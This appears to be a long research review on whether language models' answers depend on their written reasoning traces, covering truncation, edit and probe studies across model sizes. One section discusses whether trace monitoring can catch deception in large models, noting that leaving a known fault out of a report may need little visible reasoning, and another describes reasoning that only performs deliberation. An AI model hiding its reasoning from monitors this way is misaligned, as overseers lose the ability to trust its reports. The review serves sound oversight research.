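For some tasks, a model cannot answer without a trace because of the built-in limit on serial computation that Korbak and colleagues describe.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this limit on small transformers, the design behind most current language models, using a problem in which each step depends on the one before. The model had to find the net effect of up to 128 successive rearrangements of five objects, with 60 possible results. Models that wrote down the result after each rearrangement were always right. When the researchers replaced that text with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing, so answers on this task depended entirely on the written results.

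Dependence is more mixed on ordinary tasks. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, He and colleagues replaced the traces of four open reasoning models with filler. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, but the models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems. A task's average dependence partly reflects how many of its questions a model can answer without writing out its reasoning.

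For the same reason, a task's average is a poor guide to any single trace. AQuA had the highest AOC in the 2023 comparison, but *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) found that early answering detected individual unfaithful traces poorly on that task. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the benchmark's labels and 100 is perfect agreement, early answering scored 34 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and −5 for GPT-4o.

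### Numbers, search queries and tools

Multiple-choice questions cover only a small part of what models do. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* compared four types of answer, using open reasoning models with much longer traces. The researchers made the model answer after every sentence of the trace and checked whether its answer had changed. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same from the empty prefix to the end, with the range across six combinations of model and setting.

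| Type of answer | Answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Number | 8–31% |
| Multiple-choice option | 50–68% |
| Search query | 53–88% |
| Choice of tool | 87–99% |

Here too, the effect of answer type is hard to separate from that of subject, because the numerical answers came from mathematics problems, which often require calculation. A guessed number is also unlikely to match the model's later answer, whereas a guess among four options will match a quarter of the time. Search queries counted as unchanged if their similarity score was high enough, so small but important changes in wording could have been missed.

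Of the four tasks, choosing a tool is the closest to what an executor does when it carries out a plan. The model almost always picked the same tool with no reasoning as it did with the full trace. But many of the requests may have made the right tool obvious, and if so, we can't infer much from this result about how much the reasoning would matter when several tools seem suitable.

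## Do larger models depend less on the text?

On a fixed set of questions, larger models usually depend less on their reasoning traces because they can answer more of the questions without them. They lose this advantage on problems with too many steps to solve without writing. In an experiment on such problems, capable models of up to 14 billion parameters almost never recovered the right answer after researchers changed one of their written steps. All of these comparisons concern reasoning traces, and none truncated a bare plan.

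### The 2023 comparison

Lanham and colleagues found that their 175-billion-parameter model made little use of its traces on some tasks. They suspected that it could already answer those questions confidently without the trace, and that a smaller model might need the trace more. If so, people who wanted reasoning they could rely on, in medicine for example, could choose a model of the right size for the task. To test this, the researchers gave the same eight tasks to models ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained similarly to act as dialogue assistants.

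On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On most tasks, the rate fell steadily between those two sizes. Below 13 billion parameters, the rate tended to rise with size, and on every task except AQuA and LogiQA it was higher at 13 billion than at any smaller size. Reasoning gave the smaller models little or no gain in accuracy, and Lanham and colleagues suspect that these models were not yet capable of using it.

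These results come from the no-text baseline alone. To save computation, the researchers did not test any truncation points between the empty prefix and the full trace. They justified this by noting that the baseline predicts how tasks rank by AOC. But that ranking came from the 175-billion-parameter model, so it supports using the baseline to compare tasks much more strongly than it supports using the baseline to compare models.

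Two models with the same baseline can have very different truncation curves. Suppose both match their full-text answer 60% of the time with no text, and both write four-sentence traces. One reaches 95% after the first sentence and stays there until the trace is complete. The other stays at 60% until the last sentence is added. Their AOCs are 0.09 and 0.35, but comparing them only at the empty prefix would show no difference.

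### Addition problems

The eight tasks differ in too many ways to isolate difficulty, so Lanham and colleagues also used addition problems. Each had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits. In one problem, the model added 95, 86, 98, 42, 16, 63, 58 and 34 in pairs to get 181, 140, 79 and 92, then added those to get 492. The researchers left out the two smallest models because they did not reliably answer with a whole number.

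On every version of the task, larger models depended less on the trace, giving the same answer with and without it more often than smaller models did. By the same measure, models of every size depended less on the trace when the problems were easier.

Two numerical answers rarely match by chance, so they usually match only when both are correct. The result mostly shows that larger models can do more arithmetic without writing the steps. That supports the limited-ability explanation, but it leaves open whether a large model relies less on its trace for sums it can't do without one.

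### The same test on open models

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on the same eight tasks. The original models were not public, so they used three open families. These were Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 together with the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion), and Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion). Their measure was the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without a trace:

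*S* = (questions with the same answer both times) / (all questions)

They call *S* "unfaithfulness". In the terms used here, a high *S* means low dependence. The table gives its value for Llama 2.

| Task | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 76% | 83% | 92% |
| ARC Challenge | 67% | 71% | 76% |
| OpenBookQA | 62% | 67% | 74% |
| HellaSwag | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| LogiQA | 52% | 52% | 58% |
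| TruthfulQA | 58% | 45% | 57% |
| MMLU | 59% | 63% | 57% |
| AQuA | 46% | 40% | 39% |

On the first five tasks, the largest model depended less on the text than the smallest did, which agrees with the 2023 result. The other three tasks showed no clear fall in dependence. On MMLU and AQuA, the largest model gained nearly ten points of accuracy from its trace, while the smallest gained less than two. A larger model can answer more questions unaided, but it may also write better reasoning, and these effects seem to have roughly cancelled out on these two tasks.

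Lanham and colleagues found that dependence was greatest at 13 billion parameters. Bentham and colleagues found that this turning point varied between model families. For Llama 2 it was apparently below 7 billion, the smallest size they tested, and for Pythia DPO it was 1 billion. On addition problems, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 depended on its trace most, whether the numbers had two digits or three. Bentham and colleagues had expected the turning point to come at a larger size for harder sums, but they note that three model sizes may be too few to show this.

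The Pythia results cannot show that models learn to use their reasoning and then stop needing it, because none of these models had learned to use it well. On every task except TruthfulQA, accuracy with a trace stayed between 18.5% and 28.6% at all sizes, about what guessing would give. On AQuA, *S* was 99.6% for the smallest model, 6.7% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 25.6% for the largest, the same V shape as in 2023. Random guessing among AQuA's five options would produce a match 20% of the time, so a rate of 6.7% suggests that the 1-billion-parameter model favored one letter without a trace and a different letter with one.

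FLAN-T5 alone showed no particular trend, though dependence on the text fell when the researchers added FLAN-UL2. Some of the FLAN-T5 figures are probably wrong, because the published ARC Easy results are identical to two decimal places for the models with 77 million, 2.85 billion and 11.3 billion parameters. The largest of the three is listed at 28% accuracy when it answered without a trace, although it scored 91% on HellaSwag.

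### Models that always choose A

A model can give the same answer twice because it tends to choose a particular letter. The smallest Pythia model did so on ARC Easy, where its answers matched on 100% of questions but were right on only 23%. On TruthfulQA it scored 100% without a trace because the correct answer was always option A. After Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, it scored 26%.

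To correct for such habits, they divided *S* by a second rate, *N*, to get a normalised score. They asked each question twice without a trace, with the options in different orders, and *N* is the share of questions on which the model picked the same letter both times.

A model that always picks A has an *S* of 1 and an *N* of 1, so its score is 1/1 = 1. Another model chooses options for their content and gives the same answer with and without a trace 90% of the time. With four options, its preferred option keeps the same letter after a shuffle only about a quarter of the time, so its score is about 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. The normalised score is therefore no longer a percentage. Dividing by *N* leaves the biased model's score unchanged and multiplies the other model's score by about four, so the biased model's score looks low only by comparison.

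After normalisation, the V shape for Pythia became much shallower, while the trend for Llama 2 remained. R² between *S* and accuracy rose from 0.025 to 0.74, so a straight line accounted for 74% of the variation across models and tasks, up from 2.5%. Bentham and colleagues took this as a reason to distrust the measure. If it tracked faithfulness, a more accurate model would automatically have less faithful traces, and they reject that inference.

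The correction also changes what is measured. The raw *S* measures whether the answer depends on the trace, and it is correctly 100% for a model that always picks A, because deleting the trace changes nothing. Normalisation is useful for finding out whether the model had settled on an option because of its content.

### How much of the correlation comes from the formula?

An imaginary family of models shows how far the division alone can go. Suppose that none of them ever uses its trace. Each knows the answers to a share *k* of a set of four-option questions and picks A on the rest, and the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. Then *S* is always 1, while

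accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

*N* = *k*/4 + (1 − *k*)

*S*/*N* = 1/(1 − 0.75*k*)

| Share of answers known (*k*) | Accuracy | *S* | *N* | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 100% | 62.5% | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 85% | 100% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 25% | 4.0 |

Dependence is zero in every row, but the normalised score quadruples as accuracy rises. If *k* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, R² between accuracy and the normalised score is about 0.88, higher than the 0.74 in the real data. The formula could therefore have produced a correlation this strong without any change in how the models used their traces.

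Bentham and colleagues also tried a version without division. They changed the order of the options between the model's answers with and without a trace, then counted how often it chose the same content both times. The R² between this rate of agreement and accuracy was 0.862, so the division cannot fully explain the correlation. But the rate of agreement also depends on accuracy. In the imaginary family, a model that knows the answer chooses the same content both times. A model that doesn't know picks A both times, and A has the same content a quarter of the time. The rate of agreement is therefore *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which is also the model's accuracy.

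Both corrections remove matches that come from a model's habit of picking certain answer letters, and most of the remaining matches are between two correct answers. The high R² is therefore poor evidence that accurate models write less faithful reasoning. This doesn't undermine the simpler finding that capable models can often reach the same answer without their traces, which is what low dependence on those questions means.

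### What this means for overseeing the largest models

The 2023 result set off a debate on an online forum when the researchers announced it. One critic saw it as bad news for anyone hoping to catch deception by reading traces. The critic argued that nearly everyone would keep using the best-performing model, so advice to choose a smaller one would be of little use, and that the largest models were also the most likely to deceive in dangerous ways. A deception test that relied on traces might even seem to show models improving as they grew, when in fact the traces were becoming a worse guide.

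One of the researchers replied that the results gave less evidence of faithfulness in larger models but did not clearly show that faithfulness falls with size. This was partly because the measure has few chances to detect that a trace matters when a model is almost always right, as on ARC Easy. The researcher conceded that large models' traces did not seem to determine their answers on these tasks, and that the wider evidence was discouraging for the use of ordinary traces for oversight.

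Another reply drew on the addition problems, some of which were hard enough that even the largest models tested had not begun to depend less on their traces. As models improve, people give them harder work, so there will always be tasks near the edge of a model's ability where it needs the trace. Supporters added that deceiving an overseer may take more steps of reasoning than doing the task. If the task already forces the model to write its steps down, a deceptive plan should be even harder to leave out of the trace.

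This argument is strongest for long, difficult tasks. It is less reassuring about easy tasks, which people also give to their most capable models. It also depends on deception being hard, but leaving a known fault out of a report might take hardly any reasoning.

Other participants identified accuracy as a confounder and suggested isolating the effect of size by comparing models of different sizes at points in training where they performed equally well. But one reply pointed out that size matters for safety mainly as a proxy for the best performance a developer can get. An overseer has to deal with a model that no longer needs its trace, whether that is because of its size or its accuracy.

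Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, applied the no-text baseline to four commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and varied how many traces each wrote per question. The results are too unreliable to use. The score is an average over traces, so more traces should make it more precise, not systematically raise or lower it. For Claude Opus 4.5, it rose from 0.27 with one trace to 0.89 with five. The paper also reports 74.3% accuracy on 100 problems, which is impossible because a score out of 100 must be a whole percentage.

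### Swapping letters between boxes

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (October 2026) tested 25 open models and concluded that larger models follow their written steps more. This seems to contradict the earlier work, but Xin changed one step and let the model continue, rather than truncating the text.

In each problem, the letters A to D start in four numbered boxes, and the model must work out where they are after 2 to 24 swaps. After each swap it writes out the contents of all the boxes. Suppose the boxes contain B, A, C and D after the first swap, and Xin changes that line to C, A, B and D. If the next instruction is to swap boxes 2 and 3, a model that follows the altered line writes C, B, A and D, while one that ignores the change writes B, C, A and D. Because every correct state is known, a program can tell which happened.

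There are 24 possible arrangements, so guessing succeeds 4.2% of the time. The models that could do the task at all did about as well as guessing, averaging 4.1%, when they had to answer problems with four or more swaps without writing any steps. The table gives results for five sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family, after post-training (the training that turns a raw model into an assistant).

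| Parameters | Steps correct up to the edit point | Correct without steps, 2 swaps | Correct without steps, 4 or more swaps | Followed the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 23% | 9% | 4% | 18% |
| 1.7 billion | 93% | 23% | 5% | 85% |
| 4 billion | 96% | 46% | 5% | 91% |
| 8 billion | 89% | 45% | 5% | 94% |
| 14 billion | 99.9% | 58% | 4% | 99.6% |

The first column of percentages is for unedited traces. The share of runs that followed the edit also rose with size in two other families, from 27% to 98% in Gemma 3 and from 7% to 73% in Llama 3. Across all 25 models, this share correlated with the accuracy of the steps at 0.99.

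### Following a step is also a skill

That correlation may arise because a model counts as following the edit only if it carries out every remaining swap correctly from the altered state. A model that cannot track the boxes will fail even if its answer depends entirely on the text.

Xin tried to rule this out by counting only problems where the model's unedited steps were correct up to the edit. Among the 12 models that could do the task, larger models still tended to follow the edit more often (rank correlation 0.80). Xin infers that small models' answers depend less on their steps even when those steps are right.

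The control does not justify that conclusion, because it checks only the steps before the edit, and a model can make many errors after that point. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got the steps right up to the edit point 93% of the time, but it reached the right final answer on only 45% of unedited problems with 24 swaps.

The runs that did not follow the edit are more informative, because a model that ignored the altered line should often have returned to the correct arrangement. The smallest Qwen3 model did so in only 3% of runs. In 55% it went wrong in some other way, and in 24% it gave no usable answer. No model with a published breakdown returned to the correct arrangement in more than 6% of runs. So there is little sign that models of any size ignored the text. Larger models were clearly better at continuing correctly from whatever text they were given.

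The paper doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because it measures a different quantity, on problems that none of the models could solve without writing. Its data also contain the earlier pattern. The 14-billion-parameter model was almost always right with written steps. Without them, it was right about 58% of the time with two swaps and 4% with four or more, so its answers would match its usual ones at roughly those rates. By Lanham and colleagues' measure, the model would seem to depend only moderately on its trace for the short problems and almost completely for the long ones. Xin likewise expects dependence on short traces to fall as models learn to do two swaps without writing.

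The type of edit matters too. Xin cites an experiment by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) in which errors planted in mathematical reasoning reduced accuracy much less in larger models. An arithmetic error usually conflicts with numbers that are still in the question, so a capable model can recalculate. But the altered boxes form a valid arrangement, and a model can recover only by redoing every earlier swap and ignoring the line above. Larger models can therefore be better both at correcting a local mistake and at continuing from a false state.

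It is unclear how far this extends. Xin used a single artificial task and switched off Qwen3's mode for longer reasoning. The largest model was small by current standards, and today's leading models may be able to do more than a few swaps without writing them down. Accuracy without written steps is worth tracking because dependence on the text could start to fall once that accuracy rises above chance.

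### Removing the last third of a trace

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested open models of different sizes that write long traces, using 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They removed the last third of each trace and measured how far accuracy fell. In a separate test, they kept the whole trace but changed a number in its last sentence. The table below gives the results for the English problems. Five of the models in it are "distilled" from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they are Qwen or Llama models trained to imitate its reasoning.

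| Model | Points lost after the cut | Share of original accuracy lost | Points lost after the changed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen, 7 billion | 43 | 51% | 74 |
| R1-Qwen, 14 billion | 32 | 38% | 22 |
| R1-Qwen, 32 billion | 26 | 27% | 16 |
| R1-Llama, 8 billion | 59 | 70% | 71 |
| R1-Llama, 70 billion | 22 | 23% | 41 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 75 | 79% | 17 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76 | 86% | 22 |

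Among the distilled models, larger ones lost less accuracy from the cut. For the two Llama models, the pattern holds beyond English, with the larger one losing a smaller share of its original accuracy in ten of the 11 languages. The exception was Swahili, where the smaller model's accuracy was already so low that it could hardly fall. These are falls in accuracy, so they are not directly comparable with a same-answer rate.

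The larger distilled models were also less likely to copy the changed number. In English, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Qwen model repeated it in 56% of its answers, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 12%. In German, the larger model still repeated it in 43% of its answers, so copying depends on more than model size.

The two Qwen3 models do not fit the trend. The cut removed about four fifths of their accuracy, and the larger one lost slightly more. Yet a wrong number in the last sentence had a fairly small effect on them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the problems in training. That could explain the small effect of the wrong number, but models that had memorised the answers should also have stayed accurate after the cut. Perhaps these models respond badly to an unfinished trace.

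Even among the distilled models, a smaller loss from the cut doesn't necessarily mean that a model depends less on the trace as a whole. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models were less sensitive to removing the final part but more sensitive to removing earlier parts. *Reasoning Theater* found signs that larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family settle on an answer earlier. If they then spend the rest of the trace checking that answer, deleting the last third removes mostly checks, and the answer may still depend on the text before them.

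## When is the answer settled in a long reasoning trace?

Models trained to reason at length can write hundreds of sentences before they answer. If an experimenter stops them partway and asks for an answer, they often give the same one they would have given at the end. The switch to that answer can be sudden, but how early it comes depends on the question, the model and the definition of "settled". All the studies below cut reasoning traces, not plans.

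### Forcing an answer after every sentence

To find where a long trace settles on an answer, researchers close the thinking block after each sentence, force an answer and record its probability. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) used this method to look for the point where the forced answer began to match the model's own final answer. It tested three open models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B. The questions came from MATH-500, a harder mathematics competition (AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

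They measured confidence by the probability of an answer's first token. This fails when two different answers begin with the same token, as 49 and 420 did in one trace, so they discarded traces where that happened. It happened in about 9% of traces overall, but in 57% of gemma's traces on AIME 2025.

Two other filters matter more for interpreting the results. The researchers dropped every trace whose question the model had answered correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The results therefore cover only cases where reasoning made a large difference, and we can't use them to estimate how common those cases are.

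### The commitment boundary

If *p*ᵢ is the model's confidence after *i* sentences, then sentence *i* raises it by

Δᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁.

Scalena and colleagues define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises confidence the most. Suppose confidence is 0.10 with no reasoning, then 0.15, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.90 after sentences one to four. The third sentence is the boundary because it adds 0.65, while the others add 0.05 each.

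Every trace has a largest rise in confidence, so the definition would produce a boundary even if confidence grew gradually. The evidence that the change is sudden is the ratio of the largest rise to the second largest, which had a median of 4.6 across 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500. The researchers report this ratio only for that model and benchmark.

The boundary usually came well before the end of the trace. For gemma it typically fell after 13% to 23% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark, and for gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

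The text before the boundary often contains serious alternatives to the final answer. Some of gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500 contained at least one confident answer that differed from the final one. These traces averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for the rest. When the model attempted the same problem several times, it tended to reach the same provisional answers.

A reader would struggle to tell from the wording when the answer is settled. Sentences that opened with words such as "wait" or "but" were about as common after that point as before it, so a model can appear to be reconsidering an answer that no longer changes.

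### How an average hides sudden changes

Researchers usually average their curves over many traces, which can make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose four traces each switch to their final answer in a single step, after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the text. The table shows whether the forced answer matches the final one at each cut.

| Text kept | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C | Trace D | Share matching |
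|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no | no | no | no | 0% |
| 20% | yes | no | no | no | 25% |
| 40% | yes | yes | no | no | 50% |
| 60% | yes | yes | yes | no | 75% |
| 80% | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100% |
| 100% | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100% |

The average rises by 25 points per cut until it reaches 100%, although no single trace changed gradually. The average curve would be the same if all four traces had changed gradually, each with a 25% chance of giving its final answer after the first fifth of the text, a 50% chance after the second, and so on. The AOC would also be the same, 0.40 by the trapezoid rule.

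If an experimenter stopped the reasoning at 40%, two traces in the first group would have reached their final answers, and the other two would be no closer to theirs than when they started. In the second group, all four would be halfway there. To tell the groups apart, the experimenter has to look at individual traces, for instance by dividing each trace's largest rise by its second largest. In the gradual traces the four rises are equal, so that ratio is 1.

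In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut the MATH-500 traces of the 7-billion-parameter R1-Qwen model into segments at points of high uncertainty, which often coincide with words such as "wait". Removing the last segment eliminated 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing 67.4% of the tokens lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. Accuracy is an average over problems, so this second result means that a third of the way through, most problems were already solved and some were not, rather than that each was about nine tenths solved.

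The small losses are also surprising because the same model lost 43 points on school mathematics problems when Zhao and colleagues removed the last third of its traces. The choice of cutting points may explain part of the difference. The model has often just finished a line of reasoning when it writes "wait", whereas a cut at a fixed fraction can land in the middle of a calculation.

### Errors before and after the boundary

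Scalena and colleagues planted errors in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 to check that the two sides of the boundary differ. They chose a share of the numbers at random and changed each by 1 to 5. In one condition, they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary. In the other, they cut the trace at the boundary and changed numbers in the part before it.

| Numbers changed | Answers preserved, errors after boundary | Answers preserved, errors before boundary |
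|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

Errors before the boundary did far more damage than errors after it, which is good evidence that the model was using the earlier text. But the comparison is uneven, because the model still had all the correct reasoning above the late errors and had no later text that might have corrected the early ones. Changing the early numbers and keeping the rest of the trace would have made a fairer comparison.

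Although the model could reach its answer without the later text, errors in that text could still change the answer. Changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers. Scalena and colleagues also caution that text after the boundary may have uses that forced answers don't detect, such as helping the model with follow-up questions.

### Answers available before the reasoning starts

Their filter excludes questions that a model can answer correctly straight away, but *Reasoning Theater* includes them. It compares three ways of finding out a model's answer partway through a trace, using DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. The first is forced answering. The second is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its internal activations. The third is a monitor, a separate language model that predicts the final answer using only the text of the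 trace so far.

*Reasoning Theater* calls reasoning performative when the probe and the forced answers identify the final answer long before the monitor can. The trace then reads as deliberation over a question the model could already answer. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers worked, says in its summary of the paper that the word doesn't imply deception.

On a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates at which the probe and the monitor gained accuracy differed by 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227.

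One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave the correct option more than 90% probability before DeepSeek-R1 began to reason, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first gave the highest probability to an answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the trace began to discuss the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

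Some of the monitor's delay comes from its prompt, which instructed it to withhold a prediction until the text showed a clear preference. It would have predicted sooner if the prompt had allowed less certain guesses, so the size of the gap depends partly on that instruction.

The researchers also compared DeepSeek-R1 with four smaller models distilled from it, on MMLU only. The table shows the probe's accuracy averaged over the whole trace, which is higher when the probe can detect the final answer earlier.

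| Parameters | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 55% |
| 7 billion | 64% |
| 14 billion | 72% |
| 32 billion | 73% |
| 671 billion | 88% |

The trend fits the limited-ability explanation, since a larger model can recall more of the answers. But the curves for the three middle sizes were similar, and the largest model also differs from the others in design and training. Forced answering has trouble here too, because at 14 and 32 billion parameters its accuracy fell in the second half of the trace while the probe's did not. The researchers suggest that a model interrupted mid-calculation may answer with whatever it is working on. A truncation test can therefore miss an answer that the activations already contain.

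Developers can save computation by stopping the reasoning once a probe is confident of the answer. *Reasoning Theater* reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Scalena and colleagues trained a similar probe to detect the boundary in gpt-oss-20b. On MATH-500, stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the original accuracy, while waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. The lost accuracy shows that further reasoning would have improved the answer in some traces.

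### Enough text and necessary text

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured how much they could cut from the end of a trace before the model's forced answer was wrong. If a correct trace has *N* steps, and *k* is the smallest number of opening steps from which the model gives the correct answer, then

redundancy = 1 − *k*/*N*.

In one algebra problem, DeepSeek-R1 had to find where the function log *x*² is defined. It wrote 86 steps, but the first was enough for a correct answer, so redundancy was 1 − 1/86, or 98.8%. In the other 85 steps, the model rederived the result, considered which base of logarithm the question meant and tried another reading of the formula. On a problem about converting between number bases, the model needed all 45 of its steps, so redundancy was zero.

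Across 1,880 correct traces from four models, average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%, depending on the model and dataset (GSM8K or MATH-500). In six of the eight model-dataset combinations, at least half the traces needed only their first step.

These figures probably overstate how much a single step of reasoning could help, because Zhai and colleagues did not test the empty prefix. An opening step often just restates the problem, so a model that answers correctly after reading it may not have needed the trace.

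The researchers gave the same prefixes to a separate judge, the small model GPT-4o mini, and asked it for the answer. By this measure, redundancy was only 31% to 60%. The gap was largest for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, whose MATH-500 traces were 91% redundant by its own answers and 31% by the judge's. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is especially good at reading its own style of reasoning. It may also be better at mathematics than the judge and need less help from the text.

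A prefix is sufficient if the model can answer correctly from it, but any particular step in it may still be unnecessary. Zhai and colleagues looked for necessary steps by deleting one step at a time and keeping the rest. Between 0% and 8.9% of deletions made the answer wrong, and Zhai and colleagues describe the steps that could be deleted without this effect as individually dispensable.

That doesn't mean someone could delete them all. Suppose a model calculates 48 in its third step and repeats the number in its fifth. Deleting either step leaves the number in place, so neither is necessary, but deleting both could change the answer. Longer passages can be redundant in the same way. For QwQ-32B, another Alibaba reasoning model, the judge could always recover the answer from the last 5% of the trace, which usually states it, and could usually recover it from the first half as well.

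*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (Hwang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that deleting the middle of a trace changed the answers less than deleting an equal amount from the beginning or the end. The model may still have needed the middle, when it wrote the trace, to reach the conclusions that remain at the end.

### Early answers that do not last

Zhai and colleagues stop at the first prefix that gives a correct answer and don't check whether later prefixes give it too. But forced answers often change between prefixes. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* found that, roughly three times per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer changed for up to three sentences and then changed back.

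The researchers tried counting a new answer only once it had lasted for several sentences. For gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort, this reduced the average number of answer changes on numerical problems from 13.8 to 2.7. For the largest Qwen3 model in the study, it raised the share of numerical reasoning written after the last change from about 50% to 70%, so the estimate of how early a model settles can depend on whether brief changes are counted.

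Reasoning traces can also continue long after the answer has settled when the questions are difficult. On three hard benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026 problems, 32% to 67% of tokens came after the answer last changed.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) describes a case where the answer settles late. Dalton truncated the reasoning of three successive training stages of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on sums of four- and six-digit numbers. The models could often give the right total before any reasoning. Once the trace began, accuracy fell sharply, stayed low or unstable through much of the text, and recovered near the end.

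Dalton counted an answer as settled at a given cut only if it was correct there and at every later cut. In every pairing of the stage that wrote the trace with the stage that answered from it, at most 18.8% of traces had a settled answer halfway through, and at most 44.4% did after 80% of the text. If Dalton had counted an answer as settled the first time it was correct, many of these traces would have been settled at the very beginning.

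The dip could appear even if the models had not lost the answer. When a trace is cut partway through a column of addition, the most recent number is a partial result, and a model forced to answer may give that number instead of the total. *Reasoning Theater* observed the same weakness of forced answering in the distilled models.

A successful probe does not prove that a model has settled on an answer, because information can be present in a model without determining its output. Dalton's probes could read carried digits from the models' activations, but altering those activations rarely changed the total as it should have. Dalton used a version of Olmo that its developers had trained to be brief, and longer traces may behave differently.

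### Difficulty or model family?

*Reasoning Theater* attributes early answers mainly to easy questions, but Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more. In their data, changing the benchmark moved gemma's boundary by 10 percentage points and gpt-oss-20b's by 25, while the gap between the two models' ranges was 20 points.

The filter probably explains much of the disagreement. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Scalena and colleagues would have excluded such traces whenever the immediate answer was correct. They also used no benchmark that mainly tests recall. Without the easiest questions, their data covered a narrower range of difficulty, so difficulty could make less difference to the results.

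In *Reasoning Theater*, the gap between probe and monitor also depended on the model. On GPQA-Diamond, it nearly vanished for DeepSeek-R1 but not for gpt-oss-120b.

Zhai and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison, because MATH-500 grades its problems from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest).

| Model | Redundancy at level 1 | Redundancy at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 58.9% |
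| QwQ-32B | 94.7% | 84.7% |
| R1-Qwen, 7 billion | 73.1% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 93.9% | 82.6% |

Redundancy fell by 10 to 27 points for every model as problems got harder. But the models differed by 23 points on the easiest problems and by 39 on the hardest, so on this benchmark the choice of model mattered at least as much as difficulty.

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* helps reconcile the two views. Whether the answer changed at all depended mostly on the type of task, and numerical answers changed far more often than choices of tool. When the answer did change, the models differed more in how much of their reasoning came after the last change, which ranged from 25% to 51% on numerical problems and from 35% to 47% on multiple-choice questions. These averages apparently leave out traces whose answer never changed, much as Scalena and colleagues' filter leaves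 out questions that needed no reasoning.

Problem difficulty therefore seems to have the most influence on whether a model needs its trace, while the choice of model seems to have the most influence on how much it writes after it has an answer. The second influence may not be model family, though, because Scalena and colleagues tested one model from each family and could not separate family from size or training. Settings matter too. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports that raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from medium to high increased the share of numerical reasoning after the last change of answer from 25% to 40% on the same problems.

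## What happens when the shortened text is a plan?

Researchers have shortened far fewer plans than reasoning traces, and the results vary more. When a model answered subquestions in separate contexts, its final answer depended on that text about twice as much as on an ordinary trace. Coding agents often carried out steps that researchers had deleted from their plans, and some did worse with part of a plan than with no plan.

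### Subquestions answered together or apart

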